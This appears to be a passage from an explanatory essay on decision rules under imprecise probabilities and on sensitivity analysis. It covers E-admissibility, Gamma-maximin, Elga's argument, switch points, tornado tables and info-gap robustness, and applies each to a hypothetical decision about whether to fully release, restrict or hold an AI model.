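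### When several options survive

E-admissibility avoids these mistakes, but maximality can still keep an option that is never best, such as gamble 5. Neither test rules anything out in the release case, but both respond sensibly to evidence. Troffaes points out that narrowing the credal set can only remove options from their lists. Suppose further work settles *p* at 0.08 and leaves *q* and *s* unchanged. Restricted release is then worth at least 12, so both tests rule out hold. Gamma-maximin instead switches from hold to restricted release, which it had rejected when less was known.

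*Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) proposes measuring how much of the credal set supports each surviving option, using either the greatest diameter of the supporting part or the largest cube that fits inside it. A rough equivalent for the release case is the share of the three-dimensional box formed by the ranges of *p*, *q* and *s* where each option is best. Restricted release is best in about 64% of the box, full release in 31% and hold in 5%. This favours restricted release, but it ignores how much is at stake in each part of the box, and the 5% where hold is best contains the largest losses from restricted release.

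Under the rule of Isaac Levi, who introduced E-admissibility, the decision maker first discards the options that are not E-admissible and may then choose the most secure of the rest. If the most secure option is the one with the highest lower expected utility, the decision maker chooses gamble 3 in Troffaes's coin example and so avoids gamble 5, which is never best. In the release case, the decision maker holds, as under Gamma-maximin.

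Another way to choose is to keep the status quo unless some other option is better under every distribution, as the economist Truman Bewley proposed in 1986. With the same probabilities, this rule would mean holding a model that nobody outside the company can use but leaving a publicly released one available. A regulator who adopts it should expect developers to release early, because release shifts the burden of proof to those who want the model withdrawn.

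All these tie-breakers involve a judgement about how cautious to be, which can't be derived from the probabilities. The analyst should not make it, because anyone who picks a rule after seeing the results is in effect picking an option. The developer's product team is a poor choice too, since it gains from release while people outside the company bear much of the harm. A body that has to answer for both the gains and the harm should make the judgement, such as a regulator or, where the law leaves the decision to the company, a board or trust with a veto. That body should commit to a rule in writing before the analyst runs the network. Where several bodies each hold a veto, as at Anthropic, any one of them can stop a release, so their tie-breaker is already to hold it.

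A board that disagrees about both probabilities and values should not average them. Suppose two members agree that release would bring benefits of 100. One puts the probability of serious harm at 0.001 and its severity at 50,000. The other puts them at 0.05 and 1,000. Both expect harm of 50, so both prefer release to holding by 50. Averaging gives a probability of 0.0255 and a severity of 25,500. The expected harm is then about 650, which favors holding even though both members prefer release. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* cites a proof by Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish that when members differ on both probabilities and utilities, no compromise pair always respects their unanimous preferences, unless the group adopts one member's pair. The board can instead evaluate the options once for each member and then vote.

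### Elga's argument for single probabilities

Some philosophers see all this trouble as a sign that the ranges were a mistake. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person has a single probability for every claim. The argument uses two bets on some claim H, such as rain tomorrow:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

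A bookmaker offers someone bet A and then immediately offers bet B. The person knows in advance that both offers are coming, cares only about money, and learns nothing about H in between. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so turning both down makes no sense.

Someone with a single probability for H never turns down both bets, because bet A is attractive if the probability is below 0.6, bet B is attractive if it is above 0.4, and every probability meets at least one of those conditions. If the person instead has a range of 0.10 to 0.80, the expected gain is between −$5 and $12.50 for bet A and between −$7.50 and $10 for bet B. If E-admissibility applies to each bet separately, the person may refuse both and give up the certain $5 from accepting both.

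A company could make the same mistake. Suppose one committee considers a product that pays off only if a model lacks a dangerous capability, and another considers a defensive tool that pays off only if the model has it. Each committee rejects its project because it might lose money, although the two projects together would have been sure to make money.

Elga considers several ways to repair the rules and rejects them all. One is to use the midpoint of the range, 0.45 here. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45, and a person who thinks the evidence is too vague for an exact probability should find that exact price just as suspect. Another is to narrow the range after each choice, so that turning down bet A commits the person to a probability of at least 0.6. Elga objects that this changes a belief without evidence, as if putting on a raincoat should make someone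 more confident that it will rain.

The remaining repairs leave the person's beliefs unchanged but require her to stick to a plan or to judge whole sequences of choices. Elga compares two versions of Sally, one who is offered bet B after refusing bet A and one who is offered only bet B. Both face the same possible gains and losses and have the same beliefs about rain. Elga argues that if Sally cares only about money, rationality cannot require different things of her in the two cases.

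### Replies to Elga

The argument fails against gamma-maximin if the person looks ahead. Someone who has accepted bet A will also accept bet B, because that secures $5 instead of risking a loss, while someone who has refused bet A will refuse bet B. A person who foresees this compares a certain $5 with nothing and accepts bet A. Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich pointed this out, and Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepted it. However, gamma-maximin sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information, which is a problem for decisions made in stages.

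Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, adds that when Elga reasons about E-admissibility, he calculates the value of bet A as if bet B did not exist, even though the person knows that bet B is coming. Chandler also argues that Elga gives no reason to accept the principle about the two bets at full strength. At least one rule for imprecise probabilities satisfies a slightly weaker version, but the most permissive rules violate even that.

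Others deny that refusing both bets is always irrational. Levi accepted that consequence of E-admissibility. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, find Elga's assumptions too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think a rule can legitimately permit a person to refuse both bets, as long as it doesn't require it. Elga says he has no further argument on this point and asks readers to imagine the case vividly. The dispute is therefore whether a rule is at fault if it permits a sure loss of $5, or only if it requires one.

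Three philosophers have designed new rules that forbid refusing both bets:

- Sarah Moss has the person identify with one distribution in the set and act on it, changing only rarely.
- Rinard's *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015) leaves it indeterminate whether refusing either bet is permissible, but definitely forbids refusing both.
- Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, has the person avoid any step that belongs to a bad sequence, and then presents a harder puzzle about sequences that still causes trouble.

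*A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (Bradley 2019) tests these rules on a version of Ellsberg's problem. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue", preferring the bet with known odds both times. No single probability can explain this pattern, because red would have to be more likely than blue to justify the first preference and less likely to justify the second.

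Explaining such choices was one of the reasons for using sets of probabilities. Yet all three new rules forbid this pattern when the choices are made one after the other, because no single distribution in the set supports both choices. Gamma-maximin allows it, since the lowest chances of winning are 1/3 for red against 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" against 1/3 for "not blue". Bradley still finds Gamma-maximin too precise, because it ranks every pair of options and so does not allow for suspending judgement.

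Elga's argument is a good reason to evaluate linked release choices together, but a weaker reason to give up the ranges. His claim concerns one ideally rational person, and it allows two such people with the same evidence to have different single probabilities. A developer and a reviewer could therefore both meet his standard and still disagree, and a regulator who wanted to represent their disagreement would need a set of probabilities.

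### Averaging over the ranges

A developer who accepts Elga's conclusion still has to find the single number. The usual method is to put a probability distribution over each range and average. If *p*, *q* and *s* are independent and every value in each range is equally likely, their averages are the midpoints: 0.11, 0.175 and 0.225. Then

EU(full) = 100 − 5,000 × 0.11 × 0.175 = 3.75, and

EU(restricted) = 60 − 5,000 × 0.11 × 0.175 × 0.225 = 38.3.

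Restricted release is better by a wide margin. Both values are lower than at the baseline because the probability ranges extend further above the baseline probabilities than below them.

Independence is doubtful here, because an expert who thinks dangerous capabilities are likely may also think them likely to cause harm and hard to restrict. If *p* and *q* rise and fall together, the average of *pq* increases from 0.01925 to 0.023, and full release drops to −15, below hold. If *s* moves with them too, restricted release drops to 25.5. If *p* and *q* move in opposite directions, full release rises to 22.5. Since 25.5 is the lowest value for restricted release and 22.5 the highest for full release, restricted release remains best however the three inputs are related, as long as each is spread evenly over its range.

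That last condition matters much more. Chandler points out that spreading belief evenly over a quantity X does not spread it evenly over 1/X, so an even spread is not a neutral description of ignorance. In the release case, *p* lies between 1 in 50 and 1 in 5. An analyst could just as well write *p* as 1 in *N* and treat every value of *N* from 5 to 50 as equally likely, and do the same for *q* and *s*.

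| What the analyst spreads evenly | Average *p* | Average *q* | Average *s* | EU(full) | EU(restricted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probability itself | 0.110 | 0.175 | 0.225 | 3.75 | **38.3** |
| Its logarithm | 0.078 | 0.140 | 0.168 | 45.5 | **50.8** |
| The *N* in "1 in *N*" | 0.051 | 0.108 | 0.119 | **72.5** | 56.7 |

The ranges are the same in all three rows, but the last row favours full release. If the analyst has evidence about which values are more likely, averaging has the advantage of using it, unlike the other rules. Without such evidence, averaging can make the release decision depend on the choice of scale, and a reader who sees only the final numbers will not notice.

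### Smooth ambiguity models

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a middle course in 2005. Their smooth ambiguity model gives each distribution *P* in the set a weight μ(*P*), as averaging does, but it transforms each expected utility before averaging. It picks the option with the highest value of

Σ over *P* of μ(*P*) × φ(EU_P(*a*)).

If φ is a straight line, the result is the same as ordinary averaging. If φ curves downwards, distributions under which the option does badly count for more. A common choice is φ(*x*) = −e^(−α*x*), where a larger α means a stronger dislike of ambiguity. Unlike ordinary averaging, the model with a curved φ can explain the preferences in Ellsberg's problem.

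To apply it to the release case, an analyst can weight the eight corners equally, which gives the same averages as the independent even spreads. The table converts each option's score back into the sure value that the developer would consider equally good.

| α | Full release | Restricted release | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary averaging) | 3.75 | **38.3** | 0 |
| 0.01 | −79.7 | **29.1** | 0 |
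| 0.05 | −172 | −18.9 | **0** |
| Approaching infinity (Gamma-maximin) | −200 | −60 | **0** |

The choice switches from restricted release to hold when α is about 0.03. Under this model, unlike under Gamma-maximin, the seven corners that favour restricted release can offset the bad one if α is small enough. But the analyst again has to supply weights for the distributions, and without evidence for those weights, the problem of scale recurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of this general kind, if it allows Ellsberg's preferences, departs from the standard theory as much as credal sets do.

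The value of α depends on the unit of utility, so few decision makers could state it directly. The analyst can instead ask how large a sure loss they would accept to avoid an option that two equally credible experts value at 50 and −50. Ordinary averaging would value this option at 0. With α at 0.01, it is as bad as a sure loss of 12, and at the α where the choice switches from restricted release to hold, it is as bad as a sure loss of about 29. With these weights, a developer who would accept a sure loss of more than 29 to avoid the option should hold the model back.

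## Finding which probability judgements drive the decision

The choice in the release case stays open because *p*, *q* and *s* all have wide ranges, but some of these ranges affect the choice more than others. An analyst can find out which through sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and recording how the result changes. This shows which disagreements between experts the developer needs to settle.

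### Moving the value or changing the choice

An input can change expected utility a lot without changing the decision. Suppose staff use of the model could also cause serious harm, with a probability between 0 and 0.02 that is the same under all three options. At 0.02, the expected utility of every option is 100 lower than at 0. Restricted release is still 11 ahead of full release and 51 ahead of hold, so experts who disagree about this probability don't need to settle their disagreement before the release decision.

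The choice depends on the gap in value between restricted release, the recommended option, and its closest alternative, full release. With the other inputs at baseline, moving *p* across its range changes that gap by 115, moving *q* changes it by 85, and moving the exposure factor *s* changes it by only 21. Ranking the inputs by their effect on the value of restricted release alone would instead put *s* first, because *s* changes that value by 21, *p* by about 20 and *q* by 15.

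In *Three new sensitivity analysis methods for influence diagrams*, Bhattacharjya and Shachter (2012) describe two kinds of test, which they credit to Ronald Howard. An open-loop test changes an input but keeps the original strategy, while a closed-loop test also lets the decision maker choose again. If *p* falls to 0.02, the open-loop value of restricted release is 57.75, but a developer who can choose again switches to full release and gets 85. If *p* rises to 0.20, both tests give 37.5, because restricted release is still best. The results differ only when the choice changes, and the difference is what the developer would lose by not switching.

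For the same reason, the slope of the best achievable value at the baseline can be misleading. The slope is −112.5 per unit of *p*, so extrapolating from it gives 57.75 at *p* = 0.02, which does not account for the switch. Borgonovo and Tonoli (2014), in *Decision-network polynomials and the sensitivity of decision-support models*, show that the output of a decision network is piecewise multilinear, so its slope can change abruptly where one option overtakes another. They recommend calculating the effects of realistically sized changes as well as slopes.

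### Switch points and the tornado table

A switch point is the value of an input at which the best option changes. Restricted release is worth 5,000*pq*(1 − *s*) − 40 more than full release, so the two are equal when *pq*(1 − *s*) = 0.008. Solving for one input at a time, with the others at baseline, gives

*p* = 0.008 / (0.15 × 0.85) = 0.063,

*q* = 0.008 / (0.08 × 0.85) = 0.118, and

*s* = 1 − 0.008 / (0.08 × 0.15) = 0.333.

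Full release is best if *p* or *q* is below its switch point, or if *s* is above its own. A tornado diagram shows the same comparison as horizontal bars, one for each input, with the widest at the top. As a table, it looks like this:

| Input | Range | Restricted minus full, low end of range | Restricted minus full, high end of range | Width | Switch point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.02 to 0.20 | −27 | 88 | 115 | 0.063 |
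| *q* | 0.05 to 0.30 | −23 | 62 | 85 | 0.118 |
| *s* | 0.05 to 0.40 | 17 | −4 | 21 | 0.333 |

Every bar crosses zero, so each input can change the choice by itself. A fall of only 22% in *p* or *q* is enough, whereas *s* has to more than double. If *s* passes its switch point, a developer who stays with restricted release loses at most 4.

The switch point for *q*, 0.118, also shows which experts the developer should bring together. Experts A, B and C gave best guesses of 0.08, 0.15 and 0.22. B's guess is as far from C's as from A's, but B's and C's guesses are both above the switch point and both lead to restricted release, so only their disagreement with A affects the decision.

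Some crossings don't affect the choice. Full release and hold are worth the same at *p* = 0.133, well inside the range, but restricted release is worth 45 there, more than either. An analyst who compared only full release and hold would mistake this for a switch point. The crossing between restricted release and hold does affect the choice, but it comes at *p* = 0.533, far above the range. For *q* and *s*, the same crossing comes at 1.

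An analyst can also find switch points from slopes, without rewriting any formulas. In *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits*, Bhattacharjya and Shachter (2012) turn a decision network into a graph of additions, multiplications and maximizations. An upward pass through the graph computes the expected utility, and a downward pass computes its slope with respect to each input. For a single decision, each option's expected utility is a straight line in each input, so its current value and slope determine the whole line.

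In the release case, each unit increase in *p* lowers the expected utility of full release by 750 and that of restricted release by 112.5. At *p* = 0.08, restricted release leads by 11. This lead shrinks by 637.5 per unit decrease in *p*, so the two options are equal when *p* falls by 11/637.5, or about 0.017, to about 0.063.

### Moving several inputs together

A developer might conclude from the tornado table that full release is the only real alternative to restricted release. No change to a single input within its range makes hold the best option, and changing two inputs still does not put it strictly ahead.

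| Inputs raised to the top of their ranges | EU(full) | EU(restricted) | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* and *q* | −200 | 15 | Restricted |
| *p* and *s* | −50 | 0 | Restricted and hold tie |
| *q* and *s* | −20 | 12 | Restricted |
| *p*, *q* and *s* | −200 | −60 | Hold |

Hold is strictly best when both kinds of release are worth less than 0:

100 − 5,000*pq* < 0, which means *pq* > 0.02, and

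60 − 5,000*pqs* < 0, which means *pqs* > 0.012.

Since *s* is at most 0.40, the second condition requires *pq* to be above 0.03, which automatically meets the first. Even with the other two inputs at their highest values, *p* must be above 0.10, *q* above 0.15 and *s* above 0.20. These limits are at or above the baselines of 0.08, 0.15 and 0.15 respectively, so hold can't be strictly best if any input stays at its baseline.

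If all three inputs move the same fraction of the way from baseline to the top of their ranges, hold becomes the best option at about 64%. An expert who is pessimistic about all three could easily give estimates that high.

Full release becomes the best choice if either *p* or *q* alone falls by 22%, or if both fall by a little over 11%. If one doubles while the other halves, the choice stays the same because their product is unchanged.

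Because *p* and *q* affect the expected utilities only through their product, the analyst can show all three inputs in a two-way table. The product *pq* ranges from 0.001 to 0.06.

| *s* | Full release is best when *pq* is | Restricted release is best when *pq* is | Hold is best when *pq* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | below 0.0084 | above 0.0084 | never |
| 0.15 | below 0.0094 | above 0.0094 | never |
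| 0.30 | below 0.0114 | 0.0114 to 0.040 | above 0.040 |
| 0.40 | below 0.0133 | 0.0133 to 0.030 | above 0.030 |

The exposure factor therefore matters more than its narrow bar in the tornado table suggests. It has little effect on where restricted release becomes better than full release, but it determines whether hold is ever best. If the developer could show that *s* is no higher than 0.20, hold would not be strictly best anywhere in the ranges, and it would no longer rank above restricted release under Gamma-maximin.

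Larger networks have too many combinations for a table like this. A variance-based analysis varies every input at once, according to a probability distribution, and divides the variance of the result into shares, called Sobol indices, for the inputs and their interactions. *Global sensitivity analysis of uncertain parameters in Bayesian networks* (Leonelli and Ballester-Ripoll, 2025) computes these indices by adding each uncertain input to the network as an extra variable and breaking the enlarged tables into smaller factors. In its tests on benchmark networks, the indices could differ significantly from the results of changing one input at a time.

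For the release case, suppose the inputs are independent and every value in each range is equally likely.

| Quantity | Due to *p* | Due to *q* | Due to *s* | Due to interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU(restricted) | 31% | 24% | 28% | 17% |
| EU(restricted) − EU(full) | 49% | 37% | 4% | 10% |

The analyst should use the difference between options, because the first row again makes *s* look more important to this comparison than it is. However, the second row shows only how far the difference moves, not whether it crosses zero, and it leaves out the hold option.

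### Methods for larger networks

A medical or AI risk network can have hundreds of probabilities, and changing each one by hand would take thousands of runs. van der Gaag and Renooij (2001), in *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks*, use the fact that the probability of an outcome given the evidence depends on any single input *x* in a simple way:

*f*(*x*) = (*ax* + *b*) / (*cx* + *d*).

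This is called a sensitivity function. The division comes from Bayes' theorem. With no evidence to take into account, the function is a straight line. The analyst can find the constants by running the network for a few values of *x*, then use them to calculate the result for any other value.

The slope of this function at the current value of *x* is a common measure of importance, but it describes only the effect of small changes. In one of van der Gaag and Renooij's examples, the slope had a magnitude of 0.53 at the current value of 0.07, but would have had a magnitude of 4.74 at 0.02. The slope also does not show whether a conclusion would change. To measure this, they propose the admissible deviation, which is how far an input can move in each direction before the most likely outcome changes.

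They tested both measures on a network of 42 variables and 932 probabilities for determining the stage of oesophageal cancer. Each row below is for a different patient.

| Probability | Current value | Size of slope | Change that alters the most likely stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A CT scan shows nearby metastases when there are none | 0.02 | 2.07 | Increase of 0.15 |
| A tumour of a given shape and length has grown to a certain depth | 0.20 | 0.35 | Decrease of 0.10 |
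| A CT scan shows invasion of nearby organs when there is none | 0.05 | 1.34 | Decrease of 0.002 |

The input in the first row has the steepest slope, but its value would have to increase more than eightfold before the stage changed. In the third row, an error of 0.002 would change the stage and could lead to a different treatment. The results also depend on the evidence. Before van der Gaag and Renooij entered any patient data, 206 of the 932 probabilities influenced the stage, but for some patients as many as 826 did. A developer who checks a release network before testing a model should therefore repeat the check once the test results are in.

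Coupe (2000), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision-Theoretic Networks*, applies the same idea to decisions. In one example, a doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below 0.045, treats if it is above 0.56, and orders a scan in between. One of the network's inputs, *x*, has a value of 0.05, and the probability of disease is 0.8*x* + 0.04 = 0.08, so the doctor orders a scan. Solving for *x* at the two thresholds shows that a scan remains the right choice for any *x* from 0.00625 to 0.65. An expert who is unsure whether *x* is 0.05 or 0.30 doesn't need to decide between them, because the doctor should order a scan either way.

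Coupe also defines a minimum deviation, the smallest change in one or two probabilities or utilities that alters the recommended decision. Nielsen and Jensen (2003), in *Sensitivity analysis in influence diagrams*, give a general algorithm for decision networks that tests single inputs and measures how robust the solution is when a set of inputs varies.

Networks with several decisions are harder to analyse, because changing one input can affect choices that the current strategy never reaches. In one of Bhattacharjya and Shachter's examples, a woman can buy a weather report before deciding whether to take an umbrella. She puts the probability of sunshine at 0.60, and her best strategy is to buy the report and follow it. Their fast method shows that this strategy is best from 0.44 to 0.67 and not best below 0.44 or above 0.89, but it is inconclusive between 0.67 and 0.89. Solving the network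 again at different values shows that the true upper limit is 0.84. They suggest using the fast method to identify inputs that may be critical, then solving the network repeatedly for those inputs.

### The smallest change that reverses a conclusion

Chan and Darwiche (2002), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, present software that finds every change to a single input that would produce a result the user wants.

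In their example, there is smoke in a building but no report of people leaving. The network gives a 25% probability of fire, and the user thinks it should be at least 50%. The software finds five possible changes:

- raise the prior probability of fire from 0.01 to 0.03;
- raise the prior probability that someone has tampered with the alarm from 0.02 to 0.80;
- lower the probability of smoke without a fire from 0.01 to 0.003;
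- raise the probability that people leave without an alarm from 0.001 to 0.923;
- raise the probability of a report when nobody is leaving from 0.01 to 0.776.

Only the changes to the probabilities of fire and of smoke without a fire are sensible. A regulator could use the same kind of list to challenge a developer's recommendation. If the list contains only absurd changes, no reasonable correction to a single input would reverse the recommendation. But each change on Chan and Darwiche's list alters only one input, so in the release case the list would not include the joint change that makes holding the release the best option.

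They also prove a limit on how much a single input can affect a conclusion. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Changing an input for a yes-or-no variable changes the log odds of any conclusion by at most as much as it changes the input's own log odds. This holds for every network, so an analyst can apply the limit without running the network.

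In the release case, the choice between full and restricted release depends on *pq*(1 − *s*), the probability that restrictions prevent a serious harm that full release would cause. This probability is 0.0102 at baseline, and the choice changes if it falls to 0.008, a drop of 0.245 in log odds. If only one input changes from its baseline, restricted release is therefore sure to stay ahead of full release as long as *p* is above 0.064, *q* is above 0.121 and *s* is below 0.184. The limits for *p* and *q* are close to their true switch points of 0.063 and 0.118, but the limit for *s* is much too cautious, since its true switch point is 0.333.

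The proof also shows why small probabilities need care. Lowering an input from 0.01 to 0.003 changes its log odds by 1.2, while lowering one from 0.500 to 0.493 changes them by only 0.03. Both inputs fall by 0.007, but the first change can affect the conclusion much more. Release networks contain many small probabilities, so testing each probability by adding and subtracting the same amount, such as 0.05, can be misleading.

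### Perturbation by epsilon-contamination

Another method widens a whole probability table at once and records how much widening the decision can survive. Epsilon-contamination gives a weight of 1 − *ε* to the original table and a weight of *ε* to any distribution at all. A probability *P* then has the range

(1 − *ε*) × *P* to (1 − *ε*) × *P* + *ε*.

At *ε* = 0 the table is unchanged, and at *ε* = 1 it says nothing. Cabañas and colleagues define two levels of contamination. The critical level is the largest *ε* at which every decision still has a single best option, and the failure level is the smallest *ε* at which every decision is completely open. In the oil-drilling problem, they find:

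| Contaminated table | Critical level | Failure level |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic patterns, given the oil | 0.0082 | 0.375 |
| Oil at the site | 0.0089 | 0.750 |

They conclude that the seismic probabilities deserve more careful estimates than the oil probabilities. Both critical levels are very low because paying for the test is worth only 2.5 more than drilling without it. The failure levels are much higher because the decision to drill after a closed pattern is the last to become unsettled, and closed patterns are strong evidence of oil.

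The critical levels also partly reflect the method, because Cabañas and colleagues apply interval dominance to outer approximations. The exact differences are easy to calculate here. If the site is empty, the testing strategy returns 32 more than drilling without a test. It returns 25 less if the site is wet and 30 less if it is soaking. Contamination does the most damage by putting the whole weight *ε* on "soaking", so testing stays better as long as

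2.5 × (1 − *ε*) − 30*ε* > 0,

which means until *ε* reaches 0.077. That is more than eight times the published level. A similar calculation for the seismic table gives 0.037. The seismic table is still the more critical of the two, but the decision to test is less fragile than the published figures suggest.

In the release case, the lower end of the contaminated range for *p* is 0.08 × (1 − *ε*). The best option first changes at *ε* = 0.216, where this lower end falls to the switch point of 0.063. Under interval dominance, which ignores that the options share *p*, the choice would count as open from about *ε* = 0.067.

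The critical level is also 0.216 for *q* and for *s*. Contamination can reduce *p*, *q* or 1 − *s* by at most a fraction *ε*, and reducing any of them by the same fraction has the same effect on their product. So this method can't rank the inputs in the release case, but the tornado table can because it uses the experts' ranges. If the analyst contaminates all three inputs at once, the critical level drops to 0.078.

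Contamination also gives rare events a lopsided range. With *ε* at 0.05, a probability of 0.001 gets a range from 0.00095 to about 0.051, so it can rise about fiftyfold but fall by only 5%. An analyst who wants to know what happens if a small probability is too high should use the experts' range or a range in log odds.

### How likely the choice is to change

A switch point inside the range shows that an input could change the choice, but not how likely this is. An analyst who is willing to put a probability distribution on the input can calculate the probability of decision change, which is the chance that the input's true value lies where another option is best. *Javelin Diagrams* proposes adding this probability to each bar of a tornado diagram, together with the value of learning the input.

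The table below gives the probability of decision change for each input in the release case, with the other two inputs held at baseline. As with averaging, the result depends on which quantity the analyst assumes is uniformly distributed over the range.

| What the analyst spreads evenly | *p* | *q* | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probability itself | 24% | 27% | 19% |
| Its logarithm | 50% | 48% | 9% |
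| The *N* in "1 in *N*" | 76% | 69% | 3% |

In the first row, *q* is slightly more likely than *p* to change the choice, although *p* has the wider bar in the tornado table. In the other rows, *p* is more likely than *q* to change it. Without evidence about which values are more likely, the analyst can reasonably say that *s* is the least likely to change the choice by itself, but should not rank *p* against *q* on these figures.

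When all three inputs vary evenly over their ranges, the probability that the decision changes rises to about 36%. The single-input figures leave out the cases in which hold is the best option, because those cases require all three inputs to be above their baselines.

Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, object that measures of this kind leave out how much the decision maker would lose by keeping the original choice. In the release case, the figure for *s* is 19%, but a wrong choice there loses at most 4. Felli and Hazen prefer to measure importance by the value of information, which combines the chance that the decision would change with the gain from changing it. They also report that conventional tests tend to overstate how sensitive a decision is.

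### Errors that varying the numbers can't reveal

All these methods vary the numbers in a decision network but keep its graph fixed. Cabañas and colleagues describe their contaminated model as a collection of ordinary decision networks with the same graph, and Chan and Darwiche assume that the network's structure is correct. If the graph is wrong, the reported switch points can be wrong too.

Varying *p*, *q* and *s* cannot reveal the effect of an arc that is missing from the network. The release case, for example, has no arc from the capability to the value node. Suppose that a model with the dangerous capability would also help partners to fix security holes, which adds 200 to the benefits of restricted release. Adding the arc lowers the switch point for *p* from 0.063 to 0.048. An expert who puts *p* at 0.055 would then favour restricted release instead of full release.

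**Missing options.** Suppose the developer could also release the model to a much smaller group of partners, with benefits of 55 and an exposure factor of 0.02. This option is worth 53.8 at baseline, more than any of the three listed options. It is still worth 49 when *p* and *q* are at their highest, so hold would never be best. An analyst who left this option out might spend months investigating when hold is best, although including it would have made that question irrelevant.

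**Values fixed by assumption.** The benefits and the loss from serious harm have no ranges in the release case, so a test of the probabilities leaves them alone. Their switch points are as easy to calculate:

| Input | Baseline | Full release becomes best at | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of full release | 100 | 111 | +11% |
| Benefits of restricted release | 60 | 49 | −18% |
| Loss from serious harm | 5,000 | 3,922 | −22% |
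| *p* | 0.08 | 0.063 | −22% |
| *q* | 0.15 | 0.118 | −22% |
| *s* | 0.15 | 0.333 | +122% |

In proportional terms, the choice is most sensitive to the benefits of full release. A developer's product team could reverse the recommendation by raising its estimate of those benefits by 12%, without disputing any of the safety experts' probabilities.

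## Measuring how much error each option tolerates

The decision rules all need a range for each input, and someone has to justify the ends of that range. For a new kind of model, experts may offer a best guess but refuse to commit to any upper limit. Two methods are meant to work without such a limit. In both, analysts first set an acceptable result and then work out how wrong the inputs can be before an option misses it. Info-gap theory works outwards from a best estimate, while robust decision making simulates many possible futures.

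### The robustness function

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion, developed info-gap theory for problems in which the likely size of the error is unknown. *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness* (Ben-Haim, 2020) begins with a beam that has to carry an uncertain load. The designer has an estimate of the load but no known limit on how far off it might be. If the estimate is 70 newtons per metre and the beam fails above 100, the beam tolerates an error of 30. Ben-Haim calls this largest tolerable error the design's robustness and prefers the most robust design.

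The method needs a formula for the result, a lowest acceptable result *r*, and a family of sets that grow with the size of the error. In the release case, let the set for a factor *k* contain every combination in which *p*, *q* and *s* each lie between their baseline divided by *k* and their baseline multiplied by *k*. At *k* = 1 it contains only the baseline, and every larger set contains all the smaller ones. Then

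robustness of option *a* at demand *r* = the largest *k* for which EU(*a*) ≥ *r* throughout the set.

More risk never helps either kind of release, so the worst combination in each set has all three inputs at the top. This multiplies *pq* by *k*² and *pqs* by *k*³:

worst EU(full) = 100 − 60*k*², and worst EU(restricted) = 60 − 9*k*³.

Setting each of these equal to *r* gives a robustness of √((100 − *r*)/60) for full release and ∛((60 − *r*)/9) for restricted release. If the developer requires only that the result not fall below zero, full release tolerates error by a factor of 1.29 and restricted release by a factor of 1.88. Hold always returns zero, so it meets this requirement however large the error.

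A factor of 1.88 puts *p* at 0.15 and both *q* and *s* at 0.28, all inside the experts' ranges. An error of that size is also modest for AI forecasting. One of the forecasts for the biology trial was off by a factor of about five.

### How the demand changes the ranking

| Lowest acceptable result | Full release | Restricted release | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 1.83 | 2.61 | Any error |
| 0 | 1.29 | 1.88 | Any error |
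| 20 | 1.15 | 1.64 | Misses |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1.30 | Misses |
| 50 | Misses | 1.04 | Misses |

An option's robustness falls as the demand rises and reaches zero when the demand equals the option's estimated value. Full release is worth 40 at baseline, so it tolerates no error if the developer demands 40. Ben-Haim treats this as a general warning against choosing options by their predicted results.

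The table also shows the most robust option switching abruptly from hold at a demand of 0 to restricted release at a demand of 1, which hold cannot meet however good the estimates are. The method gives no credit for exceeding the demand, so at a demand of 0 the 51 that restricted release is expected to bring does not count in its favor. The choice of demand therefore largely determines whether the model is released, and a board should know this before it picks a round number like zero.

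Under Expert A's more optimistic estimate, *q* = 0.08, full release is worth 68 and restricted release 55.2. The demand then also determines which of the two tolerates more error. At a demand of 55, full release tolerates a factor of 1.19 and restricted release only 1.01. At a demand of 40, restricted release tolerates a factor of 1.61 and full release only 1.37. The order changes at a demand of about 51. Ben-Haim (2025), in *Info-Gap Theory*, calls this type of choice an "innovation dilemma", in which a planner must weigh a promising new policy against a more familiar one.

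Info-gap theory also measures opportuneness, the smallest error at which a much better result becomes possible. Full release could reach a result of 80 if all three baselines are too high by a factor of 1.73. Restricted release can never reach 80, because its benefits are at most 60.

### How the scale of error changes the ranking

Multiplying every input by the same factor is a choice that the evidence may not support. The next table keeps the demand at 30 and changes only how the error grows.

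| How the error grows | Full release tolerates | Restricted release tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| All three inputs rise by the same factor | 1.08 | 1.49 |
| All three inputs rise by the same amount | 0.008 | 0.058 |
| Each input moves the same share of the way to the top of its range | 6% | 36% |
| Only *s* rises, by a factor | Any error | 3.33 |

Restricted release is ahead in the first three rows, but the order reverses in the last row because the value of full release doesn't depend on *s*. That row would suit a developer who had measured the model's capabilities well but was using an untried system of access controls.

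The third row also needs the experts' ranges, which info-gap theory was supposed to make unnecessary. An analyst who refuses to use them still has to say how an error in *p* compares with an error in *s*. That is a smaller commitment than endorsing a range, but people may dispute it for the same reasons.

### Sniedovich's criticism

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has argued against info-gap theory since 2006. *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sniedovich, 2007) raises two separate objections to it.

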